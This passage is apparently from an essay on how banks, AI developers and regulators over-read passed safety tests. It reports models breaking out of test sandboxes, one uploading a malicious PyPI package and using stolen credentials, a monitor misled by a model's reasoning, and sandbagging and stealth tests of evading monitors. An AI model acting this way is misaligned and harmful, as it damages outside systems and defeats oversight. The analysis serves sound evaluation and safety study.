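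Five months after the 2011 results, supervisors asked banks to raise €115 billion, 46 times the shortfall found in the test. The request shows that supervisors no longer considered a pass sufficient. However, the ratio does not measure the test's error, because supervisors added an extra buffer in the later exercise to calm the markets.

### Whether investors discounted the passes

Some analysts saw the weakness of the 2010 test immediately. *Europe's Banks Sail Through Stress Test*, from the investment research firm Morningstar, called the test's failure to include a government default its most glaring deficiency. But shares in Allied Irish rose by as much as 5.4% after the bank passed, so other investors gave the result some weight. That does not prove they gave it too much weight, since even a weak test should make a bank that passes look slightly safer.

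*Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* compares markets before and after several tests. In the months after the 2010 results, European bank shares rose by 2.3% and became less volatile, but the cost of insuring against a government default kept rising. After the 2011 results, bank shares fell by 21.7% and their volatility more than doubled. *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?* (2015) finds that the 2011 test was the only EU-wide one from 2009 to 2013 with a significantly negative market reaction.

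A fall in prices could mean that investors distrusted the test or that the debt crisis was worsening. Ellahie (2012), in *Capital Market Consequences of EU Bank Stress Tests*, compared the tested banks with similar firms and found that uncertainty about the banks' value increased after the 2011 results, but could not separate these two explanations. Resti (2013), in *Supervisors as Information Producers*, found that the same test gave investors valuable information they had not anticipated.

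These findings are compatible, because investors could learn a great deal from the 2011 report without trusting its list of passes and failures. According to Ellahie, supervisors published 3,200 figures that year, up from 142 in 2010. The new figures included each bank's lending in each country, and they helped predict which banks' shares would fall.

Over a longer period, investors did respond to the verdicts. *Regulatory Stress Testing and Bank Performance* (Ahnert, Vogt and colleagues, 2020) studied 12 US and European tests from 2010 to 2018. In the published version, shares in banks that passed gained an average of 0.5% on the day of the results, relative to what the researchers expected, and shares in banks that failed lost 1.74%. Investors may have responded less to passes because they expected most banks to pass, rather than because they underread the results. If they expected 78%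 of banks to pass, gains and losses of these sizes would cancel out on average, as they should when prices already reflect expectations.

ECB (2022) likewise reports that share prices followed banks' results closely on the day after publication but only weakly on the day before. None of these studies compares prices with the true risk that a bank would fail, so they can't show whether investors read the passes correctly.

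The supervisors' own beliefs are harder to establish. Cayman Compass' *Seven EU banks fail stress test* reports that Spain's central bank said the 2010 test "confirms that the Spanish banking system is sound". But a central bank that doubts its country's banks has good reason not to say so, because depositors might withdraw their money. Bankia, a large Spanish bank, passed the 2011 test and needed restructuring within months. Supervisors also recommended in 2011 that some banks that had passed narrowly raise more capital, so they did not treat every pass as proof of safety.

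### Lucky escapes that look like passes

An organization that has relied on a doubtful test for years without an accident may treat that record as further proof of safety. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) examined how people judge near misses. Students, NASA staff and contractors read about the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission who had not investigated a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the spacecraft was lost.

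Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and well above the one who lost the spacecraft, although all three had made the same decisions. In another experiment, people had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dangerous storm. They were more willing to take the risk if they knew earlier rovers had come through such storms undamaged. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that after a near miss, the same probability of damage feels less threatening.

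A near miss like the spacecraft's should lower confidence that the craft is safe. Suppose a suspected flaw has a 50% chance of being real and, if real, causes trouble on half of all missions. A smooth mission lowers the chance that the flaw is real to 33%. A mission that the flaw nearly destroys raises the chance to 100%, so counting that mission as a success treats a warning as a passed test. Similarly, if an AI model attempts something harmful during a test and fails only because it lacks a tool, its developer has learned that the model will make the attempt.

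These experiments used fictional cases, and judging a manager differs from estimating a risk. They still suggest that experience can strengthen misplaced confidence, even in an organization that investigates accidents as thoroughly as NASA.

### Aviation's limits on what testing can prove

An industry can write the limits of testing into its rules, as civil aviation has. Regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, showed that testing cannot establish such a low rate for software.

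If software fails at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*T*). This probability drops to 5% when λ*T* is about 3. Testers who see no failure in *T* hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*T*, which is another form of the rule of three.

| Testing without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, per hour |
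|---|---|
| One computer for a year | 3.4 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 computers for a year | 3.4 in 10 million |
| 1,000 computers for 342 years | 1 in a billion |

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayes' rule. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, software that has run for *T* hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another *T* hours without failing, however large *T* is.

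Engineers cannot easily get around this limit by installing several versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates. Programmers who work separately often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the versions can fail together. Multiplying the miss rates of related AI tests is the same error.

DO-178B, the aviation software standard, concluded in 1992 that existing methods of estimating software reliability could not give the confidence required. Manufacturers instead have to show that they followed specified steps in design, review and testing, with stricter requirements for software whose failure could cause a crash. Following these steps doesn't prove that the software is as reliable as required, but the rule stops manufacturers from presenting a clean test record as proof.

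Fewer tests are needed when a higher failure rate is tolerable. An AI developer that ran a million independent and realistic test sessions without a serious incident could be 95% confident that the rate was below three per million. That could still mean up to 3,000 incidents over a billion sessions of real use. The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use and the testers would recognize every incident.

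### Misjudgement or incentive

Ames, Fannie Mae and Dexia are well known because their passes were wrong, so these cases can't show how often passes are wrong. In the European tests, 84 banks passed in 2010 and 82 in 2011. At least two banks in each group, or about 2.4%, soon needed rescue or major restructuring. By this count, someone who had expected 2% or 3% of the passing banks to be in trouble would not have been overconfident. But the count is probably too low, because governments and the European Central Bank supported many other banks that might otherwise have failed.

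The cases are useful mainly for showing why organizations rely on weak tests. Officials who rely on a test because they misjudge it will probably change course once they learn how unreliable it is, but better information may make little difference to officials who rely on it because of their incentives.

Some of the evidence fits misjudgement. OFHEO's forecasts were only slightly wrong between 2002 and 2006, so its staff could honestly have believed in the model then. The Energy Department abandoned general polygraph screening after scientists criticized it, although slowly.

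Incentives better explain the European tests. Analysts publicly pointed out in 2010 that the tests left out a government default, so supervisors almost certainly knew. Acharya and colleagues argue that supervisors could not risk failing many banks in 2011 because they had no clear plan for providing those banks with capital. Announcing large shortfalls without such a plan could have caused a panic. Problems persisted after the crisis. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 test excluded some risky banks and did not ensure a minimum level of severity for every country.

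A pass can also justify a decision that officials have already made. Spain's central bank said that the 2010 results substantiated the restructuring it had pursued over the previous year. A documented pass also makes officials easier to defend if something goes wrong, even if they privately doubted the test. AI companies that want to release a model have a similar reason to value a pass.

When US supervisors stress-tested 19 banks in 2009, the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. The supervisors told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion. In Europe's stress tests, 8% of banks failed in 2010 and 9% in 2011. The banks, scenarios and standards also differed, so the promise of capital may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of the gap, telling European supervisors what share of weak banks their tests missed would not have led them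 to fail many more banks.

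## How AI developers treat passed evaluations

AI developers usually choose their own safety tests, run many of them, and decide what a pass allows. Banks, by contrast, take stress tests written by their supervisors. Developers know more about a test's weaknesses than an outside reader does, and they gain the most from a favourable reading. Their published frameworks and reports state what they concluded from particular results, but not always what their staff believed.

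### What a pass permits

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for severe risks that lists abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. If the company concludes that a model lacks such an ability, it can proceed without that protection.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of danger, High and Critical, for each ability the company tracks. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model could do in real use, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend. The company says it allows for this uncertainty but does not say how much. OpenAI (2026) still calls the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how sure the company must be that a safeguard works.

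Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels". Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe early-warning evaluations meant to alert the company before a model reaches such a level. They say that Google also applies some protections before that point. Acting on results below the dangerous level gives the company a safety margin. Google assesses the test results together with other evidence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, finds that the latest version still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

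Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so outsiders can track its safety margins over time. The table is based on that log and the current version of the policy (2026).

| | 2023 policy | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | A sixfold buffer in scale below the dangerous level | An informal estimate of how further progress would change the results | No fixed margin |
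| Elicitation | 1% of compute | Enough to match the expected efforts of attackers | No fixed amount |
| Reassessment | After three months of improvements | After six months of improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute | A report on all major models every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier ones |

Anthropic said it dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It had already had trouble applying the rule. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic believed that the risk of substantially underestimating its models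 was low, but the review contains no measurement to support this.

A safety margin protects against poor elicitation only if it is at least as large as the error that poor elicitation causes. Project Naptime's better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score about 14-fold, so a company that considered a score of 50% dangerous would have needed to act at about 3.5% to allow for an error that large.

Under its current policy, Anthropic writes a Risk Report that assesses the danger and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and another senior official then decide whether the assessment is adequate. Passing an evaluation does not automatically permit release. Anthropic recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but it stops short of committing to meet this standard regardless of what competitors do. It also says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations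 will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

This flexibility lets Anthropic discount a pass that it distrusts, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a different result would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic has to produce the extra analyses only when it determines that a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than earlier ones. If its tests miss a new ability, the company may not realize that an extra analysis is needed.

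### From test result to conclusion

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, to vetted users. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. It kept the biological safeguards from the previous model.

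"Some uncertainty" could mean a 2% or a 20% chance that the model had crossed the higher threshold. Less depended on the answer because Anthropic promises in its policy that a model above that threshold will have protections at least as strong as the existing ones, applied to a wider range of uses. If the company had read too much into the pass, some additional uses would have gone unprotected, but the existing safeguards would have remained.

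Those safeguards also have to be in use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an eleven-month gap in filter coverage. A reader who interpreted the capability tests correctly but assumed that the filters covered every user would still have underestimated the danger.

The reasoning is harder to follow when a company rules out a danger. In 2025, OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden information. According to Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of these challenges without internet access. OpenAI did not say what score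 would have been sufficient, so readers could not tell how close the model came to being judged dangerous. The company may still have had good reasons for its conclusion, since real targets can be much harder than practice ones.

In August 2026, OpenAI reached a different conclusion about its model Astra, announcing that recent test results and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI considers a model Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI (2026) still released the model that September as GPT-6 Astra, its first to reach the Critical level.

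The evidence behind a pass on automated AI research has weakened as models have improved. Anthropic's current policy sets the threshold at the point where models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or where the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR (2026), an independent evaluation organization, judged that Anthropic's report that month did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

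In June, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 as well below the level of its human engineers. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), the company still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its internal research, but was less confident than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. A saturated test can no longer produce a convincing pass, so the company has to rely more on judgement.

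The meaning of a pass can also change when a company revises a threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the research threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress while other factors slowed it by the same amount. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify the beginning of runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in that case. A model could therefore double the productivity of AI research and remain below the threshold, so a pass does not show that AI has little effect on research.

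In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic concedes several weaknesses in the arguments of its August report without changing the conclusions. Keeping the conclusions would be correct if they already allowed for those weaknesses. Otherwise, the company behaved like Musolff and Zimmermann's participants, who admitted that they might have the wrong formula and then acted as if they were certain.

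### Caution when danger could not be ruled out

Developers have sometimes treated an unclear result as if the test had found a dangerous capability. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people trying to make biological weapons. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the company released it under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and use software for its users. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having High capability.

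In one later case, OpenAI made an announcement about Astra before it had settled whether the model met the Critical threshold. In another, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous requests can resemble ordinary research. The block let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it worked on more precise filters.

These decisions show that the companies do not always take the absence of a clear warning as proof of safety. But precaution is easier when the company can still release the model. Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, Astra and Fable 5 all reached users, so these cases cannot show how the companies would have read ambiguous results if caution had meant giving up a release.

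The companies had also seen worrying evidence. Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent had not clearly passed, so their cases show more about how developers handle results near a threshold than about how they read a comfortable pass. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released with Opus 4, is a better example of a comfortable pass. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the level that would require the stricter biological safeguards, and released it without them.

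Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its test thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion about Sonnet 4 depended on. The company repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That would be reassuring if Opus 4 were only just capable enough to be dangerous, but if Opus 4 is far more capable than that, Sonnet 4 could be dangerous too.

### Whether the reports support their conclusions

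Stein-Perlman complains that all three developers published test results and said their models were not too dangerous, but usually did not explain how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, did well on one of four biological tests and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why o3 had not already reached that point.

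A high score on such a test does not necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. A model may know the right laboratory procedure and still be unable to help a novice carry it out. Many harmless models would then score well too, so a high score would be weak evidence of danger. A low score could still be strong evidence of safety, because a model that lacks the necessary knowledge is unlikely to be able to provide it. But if a company relies on low scores as evidence of safety, it needs a different argument once its model scores well.

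Anthropic acknowledged this problem for one test when it released Claude Sonnet 3.7. It said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, was no longer valid for ruling out danger because scores had become too high. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic did not repeat this warning for the Claude 4 models and only said that they were below the test's threshold. A company can reasonably drop a test that harmless models also fail, but if it dropped every test that a model failed, every model would pass the remaining tests, and those passes would provide no information.

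Google DeepMind gave readers less information. The company concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help users through the most difficult stages. The results it shared came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. On hacking, Stein-Perlman thought Google DeepMind's reported results were low enough to suggest its models were safe, though the company had not stated its thresholds.

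Stein-Perlman also argues that the companies underestimate their models' capabilities because they elicit them poorly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. If the scores were comparable, changing the evaluator raised the score ten times as much as changing the model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman suspects the reason is that Anthropic's elicitation was worse.

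Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, according to Stein-Perlman, and later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model has a 15% chance of solving a task in one attempt, it has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. (RE-Bench scores are not simple success rates, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.)

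The relevant figure depends on the danger. A researcher can try an experiment eight times and keep the best result, so the higher figure better represents how much the model could speed up research. The lower figure may be more relevant to attacks, because an attacker who sets off an alarm on the first attempt may not get another. The change in score is strong evidence that a single number can mislead readers, but weaker evidence that Google DeepMind read too much into its own test, because the company might have considered even 0.72 safe.

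In its policy, Anthropic partly answers the demand for fixed thresholds. In 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance, saying that predefined tests might miss new risks or flag a model well before it became dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often. This is a reasonable defence of changing tests, but a company that changes its tests can still explain afterwards which results led to its conclusion and what would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman asks for this explanation, and the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in 2026 come closer to it because the company must now publish its reasoning about each threat.

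Developers still report their evaluations unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommends greater transparency where developers still disclose little. Developers also still commonly compare new models with older ones. OpenAI, for example, describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios. Readers can learn from this that the new model is an improvement, but not how often it still behaves dangerously.

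Stein-Perlman mainly criticizes developers for missing explanations. The criticism shows that their readers were often given a conclusion without the information needed to discount it. It cannot establish how often developers themselves read too much into passed tests, because a company can have a sound argument that it does not publish.

### Break-ins that earlier assessments had not predicted

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that several of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company could then compare the models' behaviour with its earlier assessments.

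In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that a misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its developers do not want) would contribute substantially to a catastrophe by acting on its own. In February 2026, the company published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. At the time, nobody at the company knew that an early version of that model had broken into outside systems in January. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it again called the alignment risk very low.

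OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents. In each, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

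At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the test environment. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. The evidence for this belief was the models' written reasoning.

In September, Anthropic revised this account and said that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident and made it clearer that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs in isolation were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted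 evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed the January break-in, which the company found only in August, after discovering test runs that the search had overlooked. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress criticized the company for taking about three months to notice an April incident. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

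Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. The incidents do not prove that the earlier estimate was wrong, since a company could correctly consider a catastrophe very unlikely and still be surprised by a break-in. The models were trying to solve the exercises they had been given, did not hide their actions, and caused nothing close to a catastrophe. But the incidents do show that readers who took "very low" risk to mean that the models would behave well under pressure were assuming more than the tests had covered. Anthropic had never tested the models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

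In one decision, Anthropic came closer to overreading its test results. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included exercises that taught the model to accept failure when a legitimate obstacle blocked its task. The second left them out, partly because there were weak signs that they made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the drop was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and the company released it.

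A drop within normal variation is still some evidence of a problem. Suppose removing the exercises has a 50% chance of lowering the alignment score by one point and a 50% chance of doing nothing, and the measured difference between two versions has random error with a standard deviation of one point. If the measured score falls by one point, the chance that the removal lowered the score rises from 50% to 62%. Anthropic now calls the removal a mistake based on imperfect information. It might have released the same version even if it had read the result correctly, because usability also mattered, but treating the result as no change would have overstated how safe the decision was.

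### What the repeated tests found

Anthropic later recreated parts of the incidents in simulations and tested several models. One scenario was a hacking exercise with no solution within the permitted systems. In another, the model could complete its task only by probing or leaving its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in. A third imitated the attack on Hugging Face.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
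|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 passed the third test completely but behaved worse than any other model in the first. Mythos 5.1 passed the second and third tests but took a severely harmful action in one-third of the hacking exercises. Readers who saw only the passed tests would have misjudged both models.

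The third test can detect one planted flaw quite reliably, yet it did not reveal the recklessness that Mythos 5 had shown on the real internet. Anthropic also gave the test to a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat on tasks, and this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. At that rate, ten independent runs would expose the flaw about 99% of the time.

The percentages in the table are poor estimates of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In the hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they had written that something about the situation was fake. They were right, and Anthropic does not know how far the results apply to real systems.

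The incidents also gave Anthropic a rare chance to test its existing monitoring systems on known failures, and it applied them to the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters that prevent customers from using Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three. A system that screens the actions of its coding agent would have stopped two. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would also have caught two, but it would probably have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given this reasoning and about 50% without it.

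Three cases are too few to establish a miss rate. One miss in three is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate from about 1% to 91%. Even a monitor that caught all three could miss up to 63% of similar incidents. Anthropic reports that the new monitors it built after the incidents reliably catch such behaviour, but their designers already knew what to look for.

Anthropic has since added the three scenarios to its standard pre-release tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes changes to the company's monitoring and test environments. Anthropic says that other gaps in its tests are likely to remain, and that building tests that reliably find every failure is an unsolved problem. This is a more cautious reading of a pass than its July account of the incidents suggested, and the company reached it only after the failures had become known.

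### Why withholding a model says little about passes

A company that withholds a model flagged as dangerous may still read too much into a pass. A flag is usually stronger evidence than a pass, so people who disagree about a test's reliability can agree about what to do after a flag. In the worked example, 10% of models are dangerous and the test mistakenly flags 5% of harmless models.

| Assumed sensitivity | Probability of danger after a flag | Probability of danger after a pass |
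|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 67% | 1.2% |

A company that accepts at most a 2% probability of danger would withhold the flagged model in every row. It would release the model after a pass only if it assumed a sensitivity of 90%, and its response to flags would not show whether that assumption was wrong. Someone who treated every test as infallible would also withhold every flagged model, so they would look just as careful until a dangerous model passed.

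Companies also withhold models for reasons unrelated to a failed test. Axios reports that Anthropic has no plan to release an internal model called Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos. This decision alone does not show what the company's tests found or how the company interpreted the results. Developers would provide better evidence if, for each model that passed, they recorded how dangerous they thought it was before and after each test and said which result would have changed their decision.

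## How governments, outside reviewers and forecasters read AI evaluations

New rules in the EU, California and New York specify what large AI developers must report about their safety evaluations. None requires a developer to record how dangerous it thought a model was before each test. Officials and outside reviewers usually receive a result together with the company's conclusion, and have to rely on the company's own description of its tests to judge how often they would have missed a danger.

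### What the rules require after a pass

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed requirements. It explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they themselves judge its severe risks acceptable. They send their reasons to the AI Office, which oversees compliance.

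Under the code, a company must apply a safety margin when it judges whether a score is below the danger threshold. The margin must take account of the limits of the company's assessments, such as poor elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The company must describe the margin to the AI Office, but the code sets no minimum size and does not require a miss rate.

A record of past accuracy could be even more useful than a miss rate. If a company checked which of its earlier passes were wrong, it could directly estimate the risk that remains after a pass. The estimate would be rough, though. If one of ten passes had been wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.3% to 45%, and other wrong passes may have gone undetected.

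The code also requires evaluators to put at least as much effort into elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, which is the standard Barnett and Thiergart propose. Evaluators must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately does badly. The company must report all relevant results, explain how it obtained them, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can form their own view.

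Five sample runs are too few to reliably show rare behaviour. If a model attempted something harmful in 10% of its test runs, five random runs would include an attempt only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must send any run that materially affects how people should understand the risk. However, the company may express its final estimate as a word such as "moderate", which one official could take to mean 1% and another 10%.

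The two US states require much less. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. By the time they release a model, these companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

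The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

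| | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, methods and random samples, sent to the AI Office | Published summaries |
| Error rates of the tests | No requirement | No requirement |
| Uncertainty | The safety margin must allow for it | No specific requirement |
| Safety margin | Required, with details reported but no minimum size | No requirement |

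Neither state asks officials to approve a model or to draw any conclusion from a pass. Both make large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company whose framework promised to report miss rates would be legally required to report them. That may discourage companies from making the promise. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It has also given a new office the power to make rules, which the office might use to ask for more information about how reliable the tests are.

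Both states forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt a company's good-faith statements if they are reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly reads too much into a weak test may therefore stay within the law. Without a measured miss rate, an official would find it hard to prove that an optimistic reading was unreasonable.

### Passing by comparison with an earlier model

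The EU code lets a company skip outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier model on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also have no reason to expect the new model to pose a materially greater risk. The earlier model can be one the company has already assessed under the code, or one that was on the market before the code came out, provided the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

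Under this comparison, any doubt about the earlier model also applies to the new one. If the earlier model had a 4.5% chance of being dangerous after its own tests, a new model with the same abilities has about the same chance. The quick benchmarks give no further evidence that the earlier model was safe, and they may miss a way in which the new one is more dangerous. However, the code requires a wide safety margin for such uncertainties. An earlier model may also have been in public use for a long time without serious harm, which is evidence that tests before release can't provide.

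### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Barrett and colleagues, in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), examined how well it supported its conclusion. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

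DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. Situational awareness means that the model knows facts about itself and its surroundings and can use them. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on tasks that call for these abilities, and the model mostly did badly, which counts as passing the safety test.

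The reviewers asked whether each result was more likely if the model lacked the ability than if it had it, a comparison expressed by a likelihood ratio. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. The reviewers did not publish numerical ratios, because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the results this way found the exercise valuable, but not its outputs.

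The reviewers then wrote three "counter-cases", which are arguments that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion. One concerned the evaluations, and its clearest point was that the 11 tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests. Nine of the 11 required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file.

A reader who multiplies miss rates would draw very different conclusions from three tests than from 11. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has situational awareness, each distinct test misses it half the time, and every model without it passes. After three independent passes, the chance that the model has it is 1.4%. After 11, it would be about 0.005%, roughly 250 times lower. DeepMind did not publish a calculation like this, but anyone impressed by the number of tests may make the same mistake informally.

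The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests informative. In one, the model had to hide the traces of its actions, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. They thought a long strategy task was less useful because a model could fail it through poor planning. In one appendix they treat the remaining two tests as weak evidence about stealth in either direction, but in another they count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. In one of these two tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

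The counter-case also raised the possibility of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. This is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model that has it may be able to recognize the test and do badly on purpose. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models that try their best, but half of all dangerous models sandbag and always pass. The test's sensitivity falls to 45%, and with the prior and specificity of the worked example, the probability of danger after a pass rises from 1.2% to 6.0%. Nobody knows what share of dangerous models really sandbag, and Hsu and Arnesen's results show that recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer.

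A failed test can mislead even when the model did not underperform on purpose. The model might understand its situation but lack the persistence or technical skill to finish the task. It might also learn more about its situation over many sessions than in a single test session. The reviewers noted that DeepMind mainly tested the model on its own, although users might give it better tools, a long-term memory and wider permissions.

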